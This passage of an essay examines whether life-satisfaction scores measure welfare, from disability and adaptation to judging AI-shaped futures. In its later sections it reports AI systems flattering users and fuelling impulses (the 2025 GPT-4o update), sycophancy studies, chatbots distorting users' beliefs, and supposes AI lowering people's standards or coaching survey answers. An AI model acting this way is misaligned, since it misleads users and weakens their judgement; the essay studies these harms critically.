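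The information condition does not always lower people's welfare. The dialysis patients thought healthy people felt much better than healthy people actually do, and might have been more satisfied with their own lives had they known the truth. It is also unclear what counts as informed for someone born with a disability. Jølstad discusses Versteegh and Brouwer's argument that patients do not directly experience full health, just as the public does not directly experience illness. He replies that many patients have lived in both states. This reply does not apply to a woman born blind, but sighted people have not experienced lifelong blindness either, and we do not usually call their satisfaction uninformed for that reason.

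The autonomy condition is harder to apply. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, knew that the kiln paid men more, but she did not complain. Nobody had lied to her, but she had grown up among people who took it for granted that women earned less. If ordinary upbringing counts as manipulation, hardly anyone's satisfaction is autonomous. If it doesn't, Sumner would have to say that Sen's "tamed housewife" may be doing very well. He could reply that manipulation requires a person or institution that benefits from it, but then whether her satisfaction is autonomous would depend on why her parents taught her to be content.

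Plant's main objection is that Sumner's conditions govern how people form a judgement but not the standards they use. An informed and independent person could still declare their life perfect because two is a prime number. The logic is fair, but the objection again assumes that people can be satisfied at will.

### Discounting what contented people say

On Sumner's theory or an objective list theory, people can sincerely say that they are doing well and be wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, for instance by giving their word less credit out of prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating disabled people's accounts of their lives as especially unreliable is a textbook case of this injustice. The encyclopedia would hold these accounts to the same standard as those of people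 who have moved country, divorced or had a child, all of whom also adapt.

Some listeners suspect that disabled people exaggerate how well their lives are going because they expect others to discount what they say, or that they are really telling people not to pity them. Listeners who discount a report for the first reason are treating their own habit of disbelief as evidence against it.

Doubting that a person is as satisfied as she says is different from doubting that satisfaction is enough for welfare. The first means claiming to know her mind better than she does, which requires evidence, such as a test of how she uses the scale, and the same test should apply to everybody. The second is a disagreement about value, which one can have with her while believing everything she says.

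Some philosophers think this disagreement is disrespectful too. Rosa Terlazzo, whom Jølstad discusses, argues that we owe people recognition as authorities on their own good. Jølstad admits that any objective theory will probably fall short of this, but he agrees with Serene Khader that it is not disrespectful to treat someone as having *some* bad values, since being open to criticism is part of being a moral agent.

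Khader's point holds for an argument between equals, in which the woman can answer back and may win. It doesn't cover a doctor who withholds treatment because he thinks his patient's life is not worth much, whatever she says about it. It also matters whose contentment people question. An objective list theorist should be as ready to question a rich man who is happy watching television all day as a disabled man who is happy doing the same. Making only the disabled man defend his contentment is disrespectful, even if the theory itself is not.

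Taking everybody at their word isn't possible either, because people contradict their earlier judgments. The women in Andhra Pradesh were once unaware that anything was wrong with conditions they later protested against. Insisting that they were doing well before overrules what they think now. Plant's milder example is a man who loved his hard-partying student days at the time but concludes in old age that his life was going badly then. In such cases respect can't mean deferring to the person, because the person has made two conflicting judgments.

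Disabled people's accounts of their lives often cover much more than satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran her own therapy practice, owned her home, served on several boards, made art by mouth or computer, and took her blender out to dinner with friends so she could eat the lobster. People who think satisfaction scores prove little about welfare can still learn from her account, and objective list theorists have the most reason to listen to it.

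## Using satisfaction scores to judge futures shaped by AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns how one misfortune affected the people who suffered it. AI may change the lives of nearly everybody at once, and some people want to judge it by its effect on well-being. If satisfaction scores can mislead about a single group of patients, they might also mislead about a whole society.

### Who proposes what

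The most specific proposal is IEEE 7010, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published in 2020. According to Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues in *IEEE 7010* (2020), it asks companies to find out how an AI product affects its users and other people. A company chooses indicators of well-being and collects data before people start using the product and again later. It also collects data on similar people for comparison, and uses the results to improve the product.

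Life satisfaction is only one of the standard's twelve domains. The others include health, work, education, community and the environment, and the standard uses both objective and subjective indicators. The standard is voluntary for companies, and Schiff and colleagues, who helped write it, had no examples of its use when they described it.

Writers on the long-term future use other measures. In *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill rates a future by what share of the best feasible future's value it achieves. He warns against committing to any particular vision of an ideal society, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its major decisions thoughtfully.

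MacAskill's argument also points to a limit on satisfaction scores. He writes that people asked to imagine a utopia might describe a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they already want. He thinks the best feasible futures might be so much better than this "common-sense utopia" that its advantage over the present would look very small. People who rate their lives from 0 to 10 probably have something like the common-sense utopia in mind as a 10. If MacAskill is right, a society in which everybody answered 10 could still fall far short of the best one, and the scale could not measure the difference.

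The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks how people could find meaning in a "solved world", where superintelligent AI is safe and well governed and nobody needs to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, in which sickness and scarcity remain but people handle them better. Bostrom supposes that human nature would become malleable. According to The Independent, he imagines brain implants that produce pleasure or satisfaction directly, in a future that may be years or millennia away. In such a world, a high satisfaction score would be weak evidence about the rest of a person's life, because it would be easy to produce.

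Of these three, only IEEE 7010 calls for measuring satisfaction, and it does so alongside many other measures. Governments could go further without any new proposal, since a finance ministry that already values parks and jobs in WELLBYs could value an AI policy the same way.

### Four futures that all score 8

Suppose a country's average life-satisfaction score is 6 today and 8 in thirty years, after AI has changed how people live. In the aspiration model, S = 7.5 + (C − A), today's 6 could come from circumstances (C) of 6 and aspirations (A) of 7.5. The later 8 could arise in at least four ways.

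- *Better lives*: AI has helped to cure diseases and shorten the working week. Circumstances rise to 8, aspirations stay at 7.5, and people feel more satisfied.
- *Lower standards*: Circumstances are no better, but the AI systems that people talk to every day have persuaded them to expect less. People feel as satisfied as they do in the future with better lives.
- *A smaller scale*: People feel no more satisfied than they do now, but they no longer imagine lives as good as the ones they used to imagine. Each step on the scale is three-quarters as wide (d = 0.75 in the rescaling model), so they report 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8.
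- *Coached answers*: People feel as they do now and use the scale as they do now, but something leads them to answer two points too high. Perhaps an AI interviewer reminds them of the best parts of their week just before it asks the question.

| Future | Circumstances | Aspirations | Latent satisfaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Better lives | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
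| Lower standards | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| A smaller scale | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Coached answers | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 8 |

A researcher who has only the scores can't tell these futures apart. A panel study wouldn't help, because it would record the same rise from 6 to 8 in all of them. But the differences matter. Welfare theorists disagree about whether lower standards are as good as better lives, but none of them should count a smaller scale or coached answers as progress.

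The scores could also hide real progress. If circumstances rose to 8 and aspirations rose to 9.5, people would still report a 6. An official who relied on the scores would prefer the future with lower aspirations, even though people in it live just as they do now.

### Why AI could move the scores more than illness or poverty

After an illness changes a person's circumstances, their standards may adjust over months or years without anybody intending it. An AI system that someone consults every day can influence those standards directly. It can tell a lonely man that most people his age have few friends, or a contented woman that she deserves a better job. It can also affect whom people compare themselves with, through the lives it mentions.

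Companies can also train AI on people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process, called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the company updates the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. If some of the reward comes from users' ratings, the model will tend to do more of whatever earns high ratings, whether or not it helps the user. This differs from the case of a spinal injury, which is not adjusted to raise patients' ratings of it.

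The number of people who use an AI system also matters. When an accident changes how one person uses a satisfaction scale, researchers can compare that person with people who had no accident. But if a few AI systems shifted the standards of most people in a country in the same direction, researchers would have hardly anyone left for comparison. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025.

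### What users approve of

OpenAI's experience shows how approval can mislead. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it had made other changes too and can't be sure how much each contributed.

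Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback, decided within days that this had been a mistake, and restored the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

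Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

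So one conversation can change how people judge their own conduct, and they like the conversation that does it. The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts, or whether anybody actually failed to apologise.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used automated classifiers to look for signs that a conversation might disempower the user by distorting their beliefs or leading them to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

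They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Where there were signs that harm had happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, but ratings were much lower where people had let the AI judge or act for them in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these people expressed regret, such as those who had sent messages the AI had written and later felt "it wasn't me".

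This suggests that ratings can reveal only the harms that users notice. A man who wrongly believes, with an AI's encouragement, that his family is plotting against him has no reason to give the conversation a low rating. The evidence is limited because only some users rate their conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't know how the same users would have rated a better answer.

### Liking, attachment and well-being over time

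Ratings collected after one conversation may also misrepresent how people will feel about an AI system later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned them at random.

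After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had got used to the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. In this randomised experiment, hedonic adaptation corrected a misleading first impression.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap grew over the month. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, although this took extra time, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

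Kirk and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and found that the warmer versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. So a company that chose between versions by first impressions would have picked one that people soon liked less and that didn't detectably improve their well-being. But the result also counts in favour of well-being questionnaires, since enjoying the conversations didn't by itself raise participants' scores.

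Questionnaires can detect real effects of AI, both good and bad. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. After six weeks, people with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen faster. They knew they had the app, so part of the gain may come from expecting to benefit.

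In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference was still there two weeks after people started using AI again. If the estimates (−0.10 and −0.16) are in standard deviations, the effects are small. During the break, participants met more people face to face, and some asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

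Most of these participants had used AI mainly for productivity, so the harm to their social lives was a side effect. Someone asked to rate how well an AI assistant drafts a report would probably not think to lower the rating because they no longer needed to talk to a colleague about it.

Longer studies exist, but they can't establish cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters. It links sustained AI companionship with less contact with other people and, through that, with lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

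The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who had were lonelier. Gallup's researchers stress that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

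Two other results from the survey bear on how far to trust people's ratings. Almost half of Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, against 12% of young Poles. The researchers warn against comparing ratings of AI and human friends, because young people may expect different things of them. This is the familiar problem of a changing standard, since a 16-year-old might give a chatbot and a best friend the same mark but mean different things by it. Young people also rated scrolling online about as helpful against loneliness as seeing friends in person, yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often.

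### From chatbots to whole futures

None of these studies shows that AI can raise a country's life-satisfaction scores without improving people's lives. They last from one conversation to about a year, and most measure loneliness, mood or opinions of a chatbot. Any conclusion about the four futures drawn from them is an inference.

There is some support for the inference. People approve of AI that changes how they judge themselves, companies have an incentive to supply it, and the effects could build up over decades. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a warm version of the AI for four weeks were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. Repeated exposure can therefore change general beliefs, and beliefs about what makes a good life might change in the same way.

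But a misleading rise of two points would be very large, and an error of a few tenths of a point is more plausible. Illness seems to shift people's standards by about half a point, and the political questions in Gallup's American poll lowered answers by 0.6 points. A month of daily conversations with a warm AI didn't detectably change participants' well-being scores.

Even so, in a country with 50 million adults, a misleading rise of 0.1 points in average life satisfaction would count as 5 million WELLBYs a year, or £65 billion at the British Treasury's central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. A ministry that trusted this figure could conclude that an AI policy had produced enormous benefits when it had only led people to rate their lives slightly more generously.

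### What extra questions could reveal

Researchers could add other evidence to the scores. The next table shows what they would ideally find in each future, assuming that people remember their past feelings accurately and that coaching affects only what they say about their present lives. The fixed description is of a typical life today, which people today would rate at 6.

| Future | Score now | Remembered score for today | Rating of the fixed description | Choice between the new life and today's | Objective indicators |
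|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lives | 8 | 6 | 6 | The new life | Better |
| Lower standards | 8 | 6 | 8 | No preference | Same |
| A smaller scale | 8 | 8 | 8 | No preference | Same |
| Coached answers | 8 | 6 | 6 | No preference | Same |

In this ideal case every row is different, so researchers could identify each future by combining the measures, though no single measure distinguishes all four. In practice, each measure has problems.

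#### Remembered ratings

Prati and Senik's comparison of original and remembered scores should detect a smaller scale, unless people judge the past by today's standards. In that case, lower standards would produce the same result as a smaller scale.

Nobody knows how well people remember their satisfaction over thirty years, and many respondents would have been children at the start or not yet born. Researchers could instead ask people each year about the year before and add up the changes, but if the correction for faulty memory were wrong by 0.05 points in the same direction every year, the total would be off by 1.5 points after thirty years.

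AI could also influence people's memories. If people learn about the 2020s mainly from an AI system that describes the period as wretched, they may remember their own lives then as worse than they were. People whose scale had shrunk might then rate their old lives 6 instead of 8, which would make their future look like the one with better lives on this measure.

#### Fixed descriptions of lives

If people rate the same written description of a life every year, a rising rating is a sign that their standards or their use of the scale has changed. This measure doesn't depend on memory, but it can't distinguish lower standards from a smaller scale, because people in both futures would rate the described life at 8.

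The description would also go out of date. Suppose it concerns a woman with a steady job, two close friends and mild arthritis. If in thirty years doctors could cure arthritis and few people had jobs, the same words would describe an unlucky and unusual woman. Readers might rate her life lower even if their standards hadn't changed. Researchers could replace old descriptions gradually and have people rate the old and new ones side by side for a few years, but they would have to decide which lives count as equivalent.

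#### Choices by people who know both ways of life

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. The same test could apply to ways of living with AI. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues' could ask participants at the end which of their two lives they would rather keep. One advantage of using choices is that rising aspirations needn't distort them. The family in the new house, for example, were no more satisfied than before but would not have gone back to the shack.

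Choices can mislead in other ways. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people wanted the AI more while liking it less, so their choices might not reflect what they enjoyed. Former colostomy patients had lived with and without a colostomy, yet they valued life with one much less than current patients did. No one can spend thirty years in each of two societies and then pick one. People old enough to remember life before AI come closest to knowing both, but they will eventually die. After that, the best judges might be migrants, or members of communities that limit their use of AI, and neither group is typical.

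#### Objective indicators

IEEE 7010 uses measures of health, education, work and the environment alongside people's own ratings. In the example, these measures distinguish the future in which lives are better from the other three. A flattering chatbot could change what people say about their health more easily than it could change how long they live.

Somebody has to choose the indicators and decide how much each one matters, which brings back the disputes about what belongs on an objective list. The choice is especially hard when ways of life are changing. Employment is a sensible indicator today because people who lose their jobs seldom get used to it. But nobody needs to work in Bostrom's solved world, and a falling employment rate might be an improvement. It is unclear whether people without jobs would mind less if few others had jobs. Harrison compared German regions and found no clear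 evidence that they would, but none of those regions has come close to a world without work.

Indicators of people's circumstances also can't show whether higher satisfaction scores come from lower standards, a smaller scale or coached answers, since the circumstances are the same in all three cases. A hedonist would care which it is, because future people with lower standards really do feel better.

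#### A ban on optimising the score

A government could forbid companies to train AI on people's life-satisfaction scores, and forbid its own agencies to reward staff or suppliers for raising them. The aim would be to keep the scores useful as a measure by giving nobody a reason to manipulate them. OpenAI adopted a related rule after its mistake in 2025. It committed to block launches over qualitative concerns even if its user tests looked good.

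Such a ban would be hard to make complete. Companies could still train on thumbs-up ratings or on how often people come back, and AI trained to please users this way might also raise users' satisfaction scores. Even if companies stopped training on ratings, flattering products might still win customers, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

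Even careful training might not make disempowering responses much rarer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict how good people would find a response. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the share of disempowering ones changed little.

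A total ban would also defeat the purpose of collecting the scores, because a ministry that chooses policies by their WELLBYs measures satisfaction in order to raise the score. A narrower rule makes more sense, one that bars the people who use the scores to decide policy from influencing the questions, the interviewers or the AI systems that respondents use. That would help against coached answers but do little about lower standards, which could spread without anyone intending it.

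### The case for keeping the scores

Satisfaction scores are still worth collecting despite their problems, because the alternatives have problems too. Schiff and colleagues argue that measurement replaces ignorance and untested assumptions about what AI does to people. Without the scores, decisions would depend more on economic output, companies' claims about their products and experts' guesses about other people's lives. Officials might misjudge life with AI as badly as emergency staff misjudged life after a spinal injury.

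The scores would also be most reliable for the comparisons that matter most in the next few years. A randomised trial that lasts a month or two leaves little time for people's idea of a good life to change, and the control group shows what would have happened anyway. The trials of the well-being app and of giving up AI both found effects on how people said they felt. Neither used the 0-to-10 life-satisfaction question, which would be easy to add.

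Long national series are much weaker evidence on their own, but they could not be reconstructed later. A statistical office that wants to know in 2056 how people's standards have changed will need answers collected in the 2020s, including ratings of fixed descriptions and remembered scores. It is also getting harder to find people whose standards AI hasn't yet influenced.

A fall in satisfaction scores is less likely than a rise to result from manipulation, because companies and governments have reasons to make people sound satisfied and few reasons to make them sound miserable. A fall could still come from higher aspirations rather than worse lives, as people learn from AI what they might have had. A government could therefore treat a fall as a reason to investigate, and ask for other evidence of better lives before counting a rise as a success.
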